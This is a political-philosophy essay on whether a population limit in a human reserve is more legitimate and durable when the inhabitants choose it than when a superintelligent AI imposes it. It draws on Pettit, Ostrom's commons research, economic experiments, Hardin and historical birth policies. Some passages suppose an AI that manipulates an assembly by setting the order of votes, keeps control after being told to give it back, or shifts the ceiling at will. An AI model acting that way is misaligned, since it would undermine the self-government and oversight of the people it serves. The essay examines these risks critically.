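Chandran Kukathas, the political theorist who wrote *The Liberal Archipelago*, is more tolerant of groups that restrict their members. He thinks a liberal society should put up with them as long as their members are free to leave. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, agrees with much of this, and would let associations discriminate by religion, race or sex and limit what members may say. But he thinks leaving must be a real option, even if it is difficult and involves losses. In modern Western countries, he thinks, this requires at least that everyone gets an education.

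Twin Oaks passes both tests easily. A reserve that held all remaining humans would offer no exit except something like Moravec's, and ceasing to be human is a lot to require of someone who wants a third child. If strict communities are tolerable because members can leave, a sole reserve would have to be less strict than a monastery or a commune.

Dividing the reserve into tribes with different rules would help only if the tribes kept places free. If ten tribes each had a ceiling of 100,000 and all were full, a woman who wanted to leave hers would have nowhere to go. If each kept 2% of its places empty, the other nine would have 18,000 vacancies, enough for nearly a fifth of one tribe's people. Each tribe would have to hold down its own births to leave room for strangers, and might resent this. The empty places would also fill up, so the tribes would have to keep making new ones.

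People who cannot leave a community need more protection within it, such as an equal vote, courts and the power to repeal the rule. Somebody must enforce those protections against the community's own leaders. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, the judges disagreed over whether federal courts should do this for the Pueblo's women. In a reserve, the AI might be the only body strong enough to do it. An inhabitant who appealed to the AI against her assembly might get justice, but each successful appeal would make the assembly less self-governing.

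### One rule from different makers

Suppose a full reserve has a rule that no couple may have more than two children. The rule could have come about in several ways, but it would require the same thing in each case.

In the simplest case, the reserve's assembly passes the limit by 51 votes to 49. Pettit suggests asking whether the losers could regard the result as "tough luck". They could if the system gave them an equal share of control and was not rigged against them. For Pettit, having a vote is not enough. The losers must also be able to use the courts, the press and public protest, and basic liberties must be protected from ordinary majorities.

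Whether the 49 have merely been unlucky depends on who they are. Suppose 56 of the 100 voters are over 45, as in a steady population that lives to 80. If 40 of them vote for the rule and 11 of the 44 younger voters join them, it passes by 51 to 49, although three-quarters of the people young enough to be much affected voted against it. The losers would have much less reason to complain if support were spread evenly across ages. But even then they would have good reason to complain if they were a religious minority that valued large families and lost every vote on the subject. Stilz thinks dispersed minorities should get special representation or some accommodation on the issues they care about most. Here that might mean allowing them a third child in exchange for land.

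Requiring a two-thirds majority would favor the 49 who opposed a limit, because the reserve would have no limit if the vote failed. If the population then kept growing, everyone's share of the land would shrink, including the shares of the 51 who had voted for a limit.

The rule may also not take away a basic liberty. Pettit thinks a basic liberty must be one that everyone can exercise at the same time. On a fixed share of land, all couples could raise two children each indefinitely, but they could not all raise four for many generations. If his test also covers later generations, which he doesn't discuss here, the liberty to have children would have to include a limit on how many.

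Now suppose the AI imposes the same rule without asking anyone. Fifty-one people get the rule they wanted, but like the members of the overruled department, they still have a complaint. The other 49 have lost more. In the assembly they needed to persuade only two people to change sides, but they can't defeat the AI's rule that way unless the AI chooses to listen. The younger voters' case is less clear. The assembly's rule was not really theirs either, and an impartial AI might have treated them more fairly than their elders did. The assembly's advantage for them is that they can expect to outlast the majority if they live to 80.

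In a third case, the AI drafts the rule and the assembly ratifies it. This could be harmless, since civil servants draft laws everywhere. But whoever controls the choices can often control the result. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a group's preferences can go round in a circle, as in this invented assembly:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
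|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Two children per couple | Birth permits that couples can trade | No limit |
| 33 | Birth permits | No limit | Two children |
| 32 | No limit | Two children | Birth permits |

A two-child limit beats permits by 67 to 33, permits beat no limit by 68 to 32, and no limit beats a two-child limit by 65 to 35. If the assembly votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins. An AI that set the order of voting could get any of the three without casting a vote, and the assembly would have approved the AI's choice by about two to one.

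A human chairman, like an AI, could steer an assembly by drafting the options and setting the order of votes. The assembly's ratification would make the rule self-chosen if it could replace the drafter, change the order, write its own bill and reject all the options without suffering for it, and if its information didn't come only from the AI. Otherwise, the vote would show little beyond the AI's skill at arranging votes.

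### Choosing under an imposed total

In the last case, the AI announces that the reserve may hold a million people and lets the residents decide the rest. This seems the most likely arrangement if a superintelligence cared slightly about humans, because it would need to make only one decision about them. It also resembles the "villager self-government" in China's birth planning.

The inhabitants would still have to decide how to keep within the limit. They could give every couple an equal allowance of births, hold a lottery, let people trade permits, or rely on some of them to stay childless while others had large families. These options would produce very different societies, so Stilz's reasons for wanting people to make their own institutions apply to this choice.

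On Pettit's view, the inhabitants' choice of their total population would not be free. He agrees with Berlin that removing an option makes a choice less free even when nobody wants that option. A ceiling of a million would therefore reduce the inhabitants' freedom even if they would have chosen 600,000, because they could not choose two million. That seems a small loss. A natural limit would remove the same option, but Pettit wouldn't call that domination, because nobody would control it.

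The larger danger is that the AI could change the ceiling. If it could lower the total from 1,000,000 to 800,000 whenever it disliked what the assembly did, the inhabitants would have to consider its wishes in every decision, including how to stay within the limit. A ceiling that the AI could not easily change would leave them freer, even if it were lower, because they could at least do as they liked within it.

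The humans could instead set the total and have the AI enforce it. That would still be an outside limit, but an example of Pettit's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it could be legitimate. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them on less than 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her tonight without dominating her, because he is carrying out her instructions. An assembly might likewise ask an AI to enforce a population ceiling that the assembly could repeal only after a year's delay.

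Andrea restricts only herself, while a reserve's assembly would also restrict the people who voted against the ceiling and the people not yet born. Bob also has to give back the keys. If the AI could keep them, the humans would have only its word that it was still working for them.

Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree. One party dominates another less when interfering is difficult or dangerous. A superintelligence would therefore dominate humans less if other AI systems would punish it for breaking its agreement with the humans, or if the humans could withhold something it needed. Pettit's standard is too strict if it means that a weak people beside a strong one cannot govern itself at all. The Sentinelese could not stop the Indian navy, but they control their own families in a way that the Jews of Bohemia could not.

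### What survives of the argument

A self-chosen limit is more legitimate than the same limit set by an AI if the people subject to it helped make it and can still change it, and if it respects everyone's basic rights. Hardly any historical limits meet all these conditions. Guigo's limit on the Grande Chartreuse came closest for the monks, who had chosen the life and whom the prior consulted, but the lay brothers had less say. The historical record is much stronger evidence that people can limit their own numbers than that their limits were legitimate.

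When a community's limit fails the conditions, an AI doesn't acquire the right to set one. If parents were drowning newborn girls, an AI would have an excellent reason to stop them, whatever the community had voted. Once the killing had stopped, that reason would not entitle the AI to decide how many people there should be, just as the abuses of a precolonial ruler did not entitle an empire to stay. Perhaps neither a council of old men nor an uninvited AI has the right to set a limit.

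A limit imposed from outside could perhaps become legitimate with time. American planters overthrew Hawaii's queen in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later, but by Stilz's account 93% of voters eventually chose statehood, which she thinks removed any case for undoing the conquest. The descendants of people under an AI's ceiling might come to support it just as freely. But Hawaiians were joining a state that depends on its citizens to vote, pay taxes and obey the law, and in her theory these contributions make the state their own creation. An AI that needed nothing from the people under its ceiling could win their approval, but the ceiling would not be their creation unless the AI gave them the power to change it.

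## Whether a self-chosen limit lasts longer

A population limit is durable if the number of people stays near the target for many generations and returns to it after an epidemic, a famine or a baby boom. A community fails this test if it dwindles away or outgrows its land. The Shakers nearly died out. The Hutterites kept every colony small but did not keep their total population small.

A rule can also survive while the population drifts from its target. To stay within 10% of its target for a thousand years, a population can grow or shrink by only about 0.01% a year on average. If replacement takes 2.1 children per woman and a generation lasts thirty years, the long-run average would have to lie between about 2.093 and 2.106. No assembly could write a rule that exact, and couples could not follow it. A durable limit therefore needs somebody to count people regularly and allow more or fewer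 births as the total strays. Whether a self-chosen limit lasts longer then depends on whether the inhabitants or an outside power would be better at keeping up these corrections for centuries.

### Rules for pastures and rules for births

The best evidence that people can keep their own rules for a very long time comes from shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied Törbel and other lasting arrangements of this kind in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines. The youngest was more than a hundred years old and the oldest about a thousand. She compared them with others that had failed, and drew up eight design principles that the lasting ones largely shared. A birth limit could meet some of them more easily than others:

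| Ostrom's principle | Could a birth limit meet it? |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Yes, in a closed reserve |
| Rules suit local conditions, and people's duties match their benefits | Yes, if permitted births rise and fall with deaths and harvests |
| Most people the rules affect can help to change them | Partly, since older voters outnumber women of childbearing age |
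| Monitors are users themselves or answer to them | Yes, for births, since neighbours notice a baby |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences | With difficulty |
| People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Yes, with local courts |
| Outside authorities let the users make their own rules | Only if the AI allows it |
| In large systems, small groups work within bigger ones | Yes, but some body must add up the totals |

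Penalties are the main difficulty. A herder who grazes one cow too many can pay a small fine and sell the cow in the autumn. A community cannot undo a birth, and the child will probably live for eighty years and have children too. A small fine might deter few people, while a heavy one would make the child poorer.

The communities Ostrom studied also mostly limited what people took, rather than how many people lived there. Törbel protected its pasture for centuries while its population grew. The article *Triumph of the Commons* uses her principles to argue that the people of Rapa Nui lived sustainably despite cutting down much of their forest. Even if that is right, they may have managed their land well without limiting births.

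Ostrom's evidence on outside rule is more directly useful. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) describes how many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local rules lost their legal force, but the governments lacked the money and staff to replace them, so in practice anybody could take what they liked. A study of more than a hundred irrigation systems in Nepal found that farmers' own systems, made of mud, rock, timber and sticks, produced better harvests than concrete and iron ones run by national agencies.

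These governments failed largely because they could not see what was happening in distant villages, and a superintelligence probably could. Ostrom's second argument would still apply. Nobody knows in advance which rules will work, so many communities trying different ones should find good rules more often than a single authority that applies one rule everywhere. An AI could run such trials too, but it would have to leave the communities some freedom to differ.

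### Experiments on chosen and imposed rules

Economists have tested part of the durability claim by having people play for money under rules that they chose or that somebody else imposed. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), people played in groups of eight. In each round, players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, whose return to everybody fell as more tokens went in. A group did best with 36 tokens in the shared investment, but eight purely selfish players would put in 64 and make only 39% of the possible gain.

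Ostrom reports that, without any rules, groups with ten tokens per player made 37% of the possible gain. Groups with 25 tokens per player made −3%, so they would have done better to ignore the shared investment. The researchers let some groups talk, let others pay to fine one another, and let others do both. Fines alone achieved little, because players spent most of what they gained on punishing each other. Groups that talked once before the experimenters imposed fines made about two-thirds of the possible gain after costs. Groups that talked once and chose to have fines made about 90%.

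Only a few groups chose their own fines, and they may have been more cooperative than the others to begin with. The evidence that talking helps is stronger. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom stressed that talking reduced overuse even though standard game theory gives no weight to unenforceable promises. In a later experiment, players of a computer game steered figures around a screen to collect tokens. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a news report on the experiment, says that communication worked better than penalties.

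The experiment most often cited against outside rules took place in Colombian villages whose people depended on nearby forests. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) recruited 112 villagers in groups of eight and asked each to choose, every round, how many months a year to spend gathering firewood, from zero to eight. Gathering more wood earned a player more but made everyone's water dirtier. The group did best if everyone chose one month, but purely selfish players would settle at six.

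For at least the first eight rounds, nobody could talk, and players chose about 4.4 months on average. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still could not talk, and received a quota of one month, as if from the government. Each of their players had a one-in-sixteen chance of being inspected in each round, and an inspected player lost 100 points for every month over the quota.

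| | Last three rounds before the quota | First three rounds with it | Last three rounds compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 403 | 537 | 366 |

The quota worked at first, and average gathering fell below two months in the opening round. But players soon learned how rarely inspectors came, and by the end they were gathering 4.1 months, about as much as before the quota, and earning less. Under economic theory, even this weak quota should have helped a little. The researchers concluded that the rule had led people to weigh the fines instead of caring about the group. In the groups that could talk, gathering fell to 3.5 months and stayed there.

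However, one of the five groups with the quota followed it almost perfectly and averaged 641 points a round at the end, against 296 for the other four. With only five groups, one exception matters a good deal, and it shows that an imposed rule can succeed when people decide to follow it. The experiment also compared groups that had a rule but could not talk with groups that could talk but had no rule, so it does not isolate the effect of choosing a rule.

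Inspection was deliberately weak, to match what such villages could expect from the state. Under the game's payoff formula, a player in a group that kept the quota would have gained about 43 points by breaking it for one month, against an expected fine of 6.25 points. Inspectors would have had to check each player in at least 43% of rounds to make cheating unprofitable. The result is therefore good evidence about rules that an outsider announces and barely enforces, but not about rules enforced by an AI that could check everyone.

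Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated the effect of choosing a rule from the effect of the kind of people who choose it. Players began with a game in which each did better by cheating, whatever the others did. They then voted on whether to fine cheats, and a computer decided at random whether to follow the vote or make the choice itself. The researchers could therefore compare people who had all voted for the fine, some in groups that had chosen it and others in groups where the computer had imposed it. The fine raised cooperation more when the group had chosen it.

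This effect may depend on what people are used to. Björn Vollan and colleagues ran a related experiment in China in 2017 and found more cooperation under a rule imposed from above than under one the participants had voted for, which they connected with authoritarian values. After a few centuries of good government by machines, people in a reserve might react the same way. Support for good rules may also depend on how well voters understand their situation, as it seemed to in one experiment that Dal Bó describes in a review of such research. A population ceiling is hard to understand because its benefits may not appear for a century.

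Games like these give some evidence of whether people will go along with a new rule, but very little of whether it will last. The Colombian villagers played for about two hours and earned roughly a day's minimum wage. They chose again in every round, whereas parents live with the choice to have a child for the rest of their lives, and most want children for reasons unrelated to earnings. The games also never passed to a new generation that hadn't voted on the rule. If a rule works better because people chose it, the effect should weaken as the voters die, unless each generation votes again. Tikopians who had inherited their limits gave many of them up within about a generation of the church's arrival.

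### Hardin's argument from conscience

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, gave a reason to expect voluntary restraint to fail however willingly people begin it. Suppose a community asks everyone to have small families:

1. People differ, so some will respond to the appeal more than others.
2. Those who ignore it will have more children.
3. Children tend to resemble their parents, whether through genes or upbringing.
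4. Each generation will therefore contain a larger share of people who ignore such appeals.

Hardin took the argument from the physicist Charles Galton Darwin (a grandson of the naturalist), who thought the change might take hundreds of generations, or many thousands of years. But upbringing can work much faster than genes, because a group that teaches its children to have large families needs no new instincts.

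Suppose a reserve of ten million people agrees to stop growing, and 99% do, but the other 1% belong to a group that grows by 2% a year. The group starts with 100,000 members and must grow a hundredfold to match the original population. That takes ln 100 / ln 1.02 years, or about 230. If some of its children leave and adopt the majority's habits, it takes longer. At 2% a year, a group multiplies by 1.81 in a thirty-year generation:

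| Share of each generation that leaves | Group's growth per year | Years until it numbers ten million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | about 230 |
| 15% | 1.4% | about 320 |
| 26% | 1% | about 460 |
| 45% | None | Never |

Departures slow the reserve's population growth less than the group's, because people who leave the group still live in the reserve. If nobody left, the reserve would reach twenty million people after about 230 years. If departures halved the group's growth rate and those who left had just enough children to replace themselves, the reserve would reach that size after about 395 years, while the group alone would take about 460.

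The Amish of North America show that such growth can continue for generations in a modern society. They number about 400,000 and have doubled roughly every twenty years for decades, although perhaps one in ten or more of their children leave. But the Amish, like the Hutterites, have been able to buy more land, which a group in a full reserve might not be able to do.

Hardin wanted people to limit their numbers through "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", which is a self-chosen limit with enforcement. He compared it with taxes, which people grumble about but accept because a voluntary tax would favour the dishonest. His argument counts strongly against relying on conscience or custom, as Banks's Culture does, but hardly at all against a rule that binds everyone. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019) note in *Retrospectives* that he left out the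 option of giving each adult a transferable right to have one child.

Beryl Crowe, replying to Hardin in 1969, doubted that enforcement would work either. Crowe thought that regulators usually end up serving the groups they regulate, and that a state cannot keep coercing people if about 10% of them actively resist, unless it is willing to commit genocide. The 10% was Crowe's judgement from the guerrilla wars of the time, not a measurement. In the example, the growing group would reach a tenth of the population after about 120 years. To be enforceable, a limit would have to pass well before then, when the group still looked harmless. If the majority waited the full 230 years, the group could outvote it.

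That reasoning could also excuse persecution. Hardin asked what a welfare state should do about a religion, race or class that had many children to increase its power, and Hofmeyr (2025), in *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited*, notes that Hardin openly promoted eugenics and white-supremacist ideas. A ruler can use fear of a growing minority to cap that minority's numbers alone, as Charles VI did with the Jews of Bohemia. A limit that applies equally to every couple would address Hardin's concern without singling anyone out, though it would still restrict the growing group more than its neighbours.

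### How much of family size children inherit

The sum assumes that one group is entirely different from the rest. In most populations, the link between parents' and children's family sizes is much weaker. People from large families have somewhat larger families, with correlations in modern rich countries often between 0.1 and 0.2. Genes and upbringing both seem to contribute.

Even a weak resemblance between mothers and daughters in family size can matter, because large families supply more than their share of the next generation. Suppose women average 1.6 children, with a variance of 1.3, so that many have none or one and some have three or four. The average child then comes from a family of 1.6 + 1.3/1.6, or about 2.4 children. If daughters inherit a fifth of the difference between the size of the family they grew up in and the average, they will have about 1.76 children each. If this repeats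 each generation, the average rises to 1.91, 2.05 and then 2.17, which is above replacement after four generations.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page adapted the United Nations' forecasting method to include this effect in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). The UN assumes that fertility will settle around a long-run average in countries where it has fallen. Collins and Page let it rise as people from larger families made up more of the population, so they forecast a larger world population than the UN does.

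The answer depends on whether the increases add up. The four-generation calculation assumes that each generation starts from its mothers' higher average. But if daughters drift back towards a social norm that stays at 1.6, because housing, work and fashion favour families of that size, the average rises only to about 1.78 and stops. Inheritance then makes families slightly larger but never produces lasting growth.

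The norm could also keep falling. Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled this in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014). In their model, low fertility comes with new ways of life, which people pick up from both their parents and everyone else. If a society stops producing new ways of life, the descendants of people who resisted the old ones take over and fertility recovers. If new ones keep arriving quickly, fertility can stay low. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a forum post on how the future might avoid mass poverty, describes a similar possibility, in which ideas that divert people from having children spread faster than resistance to those ideas.

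Evidence from the past two centuries supports the doubters so far. People from large families must have been over-represented in every generation, yet family size fell in nearly every country, usually by far more than inheritance could have raised it. Even the Hutterites began having fewer children. But two centuries is only about seven generations, and a reserve would need its limit to work for much longer. A reserve might also have fewer new ways of life to hold fertility down than the modern world does. If its rulers or inhabitants tried to keep old customs unchanged, they might prevent the changes that had kept families small.

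A commenter on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* compares the breakdown of a population limit to cancer. Mutations keep appearing that let cells divide without limit, but the body signals cells to stop and its immune system destroys most of those that don't. A society could likewise add controls faster than people found ways round them. This is another argument for an enforced limit that changes over time. The comparison doesn't extend to the remedy, because a society must not kill people for having too many children.

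### When there are too few births

For now, more than half of all countries have fertility below the replacement level of about 2.1 births per woman, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Nearly a fifth, including China, Italy and South Korea, are below 1.4. The report puts world fertility at about 2.25 and projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then begin to fall.

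A reserve with this pattern would need a minimum population more than a maximum. If women averaged 1.4 children and replacement took 2.1, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the last. Ten million people would become about 1.3 million in 150 years and about 170,000 in 300. A maximum of ten million would never affect them, though people might credit it with keeping the population below that number. An outside power could also give unused land to others, as governments with growing populations have often done.

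Governments have found it much easier to prevent births than to produce them. South Korea spent roughly 280 trillion won between 2006 and 2021 trying to raise its birth rate, but fertility fell from 1.13 to 0.81 births per woman. In Romania, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government banned most abortions in 1966, and births per woman jumped from 1.9 to 3.7 within a year. Couples then found other ways to avoid having children, including illegal abortions that killed thousands of women, and by 1983 the rate was back to about two. The government that replaced him in December 1989 lifted the ban almost at once.

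A community that chose its own minimum population could not force reluctant couples to have children without doing something very like what Ceaușescu did. It could pay parents, shorten working hours or share childcare, and a reserve supplied by machines would have the resources for all of this. It is unknown whether these measures would be enough. Longer lives would give the community more time, and medicine might let people have children later. An AI could keep the population at its minimum indefinitely by raising children without willing parents. But those children would depend on the AI for their upbringing as well as their land, and would hardly be a self-governing people when they grew up.

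### How outside limits fail

Birth limits imposed from outside have usually failed because people evaded them, people resented them, or the ruler's aims changed. All three happened with China's birth limits, on which couples had no vote.

China's 2010 census found about 13 million people without household registration, many because their parents had broken the birth rules. Without registration they had trouble attending school or seeing a doctor. The younger sons of Bohemia's Jews had similarly evaded their limit by marrying without the state's permission. In both cases the rulers could have caught more people, but each extra inspection would have cost money and lost them goodwill.

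Resentment is a bigger threat to a government that can lose power. During India's Emergency, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had suspended ordinary politics, officials sterilised more than eight million people in 1976–77, most of them poor and many under pressure. Voters removed her party from power in March 1977, and sterilisations fell below a million the following year. The campaign also made many people suspicious of all family planning, so it may have reduced the use of methods they would otherwise have chosen.

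China's one-child policy ended mainly because the government's aims changed. It had limited most urban couples to one child since about 1980, but it allowed all couples two from 2016 and three from 2021. In 2025 it began paying parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. The one-child limit lasted about 35 years, little more than one generation, while the Bohemian limit lasted 122. Many of the pasture rules Ostrom studied had lasted much longer than either.

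Evasion might not be a problem for a far stronger AI. It could detect every pregnancy, and perhaps make people infertile until they had permission to have a child. The Colombian quota wore off because players learned that they would seldom be caught, and people in such a reserve would not learn that. The AI would have to watch people's bodies and homes very closely, though, and one that cared even slightly about human happiness might refuse. If it did, some evasion would return.

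Resentment could not remove such an AI from power, but it might still push the population below the target without anyone breaking a rule, because people who felt like kept animals might stop wanting children. Or people might accept the AI's ceiling cheerfully, as many Tikopians accepted the church's rules about marriage. An outsider whom people trust can be better than their own chiefs at getting them to accept a limit, at least for a while.

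Without evasion or resentment, the limit would last as long as the AI kept wanting it. If the AI had a one in ten thousand chance of changing its mind each year, the limit would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly chance were one in a thousand, the limit's chance of lasting that long would be 37%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether the risk would stay constant. Other AI systems might overthrow the one that made the promise, or it might alter itself or find a better use for the land.

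People change their minds often enough that a self-chosen limit would probably go through many versions in a thousand years. Those changes matter less than they might seem to, because durability here depends on a stable population rather than a fixed rule. An assembly that dropped its ceiling would have decades to reconsider before the population doubled. The inhabitants could waste that time arguing, or let a growing group reach a majority, but they would see the crowding coming. If an AI decided to halve the reserve, they would have no such warning and nobody to appeal to.
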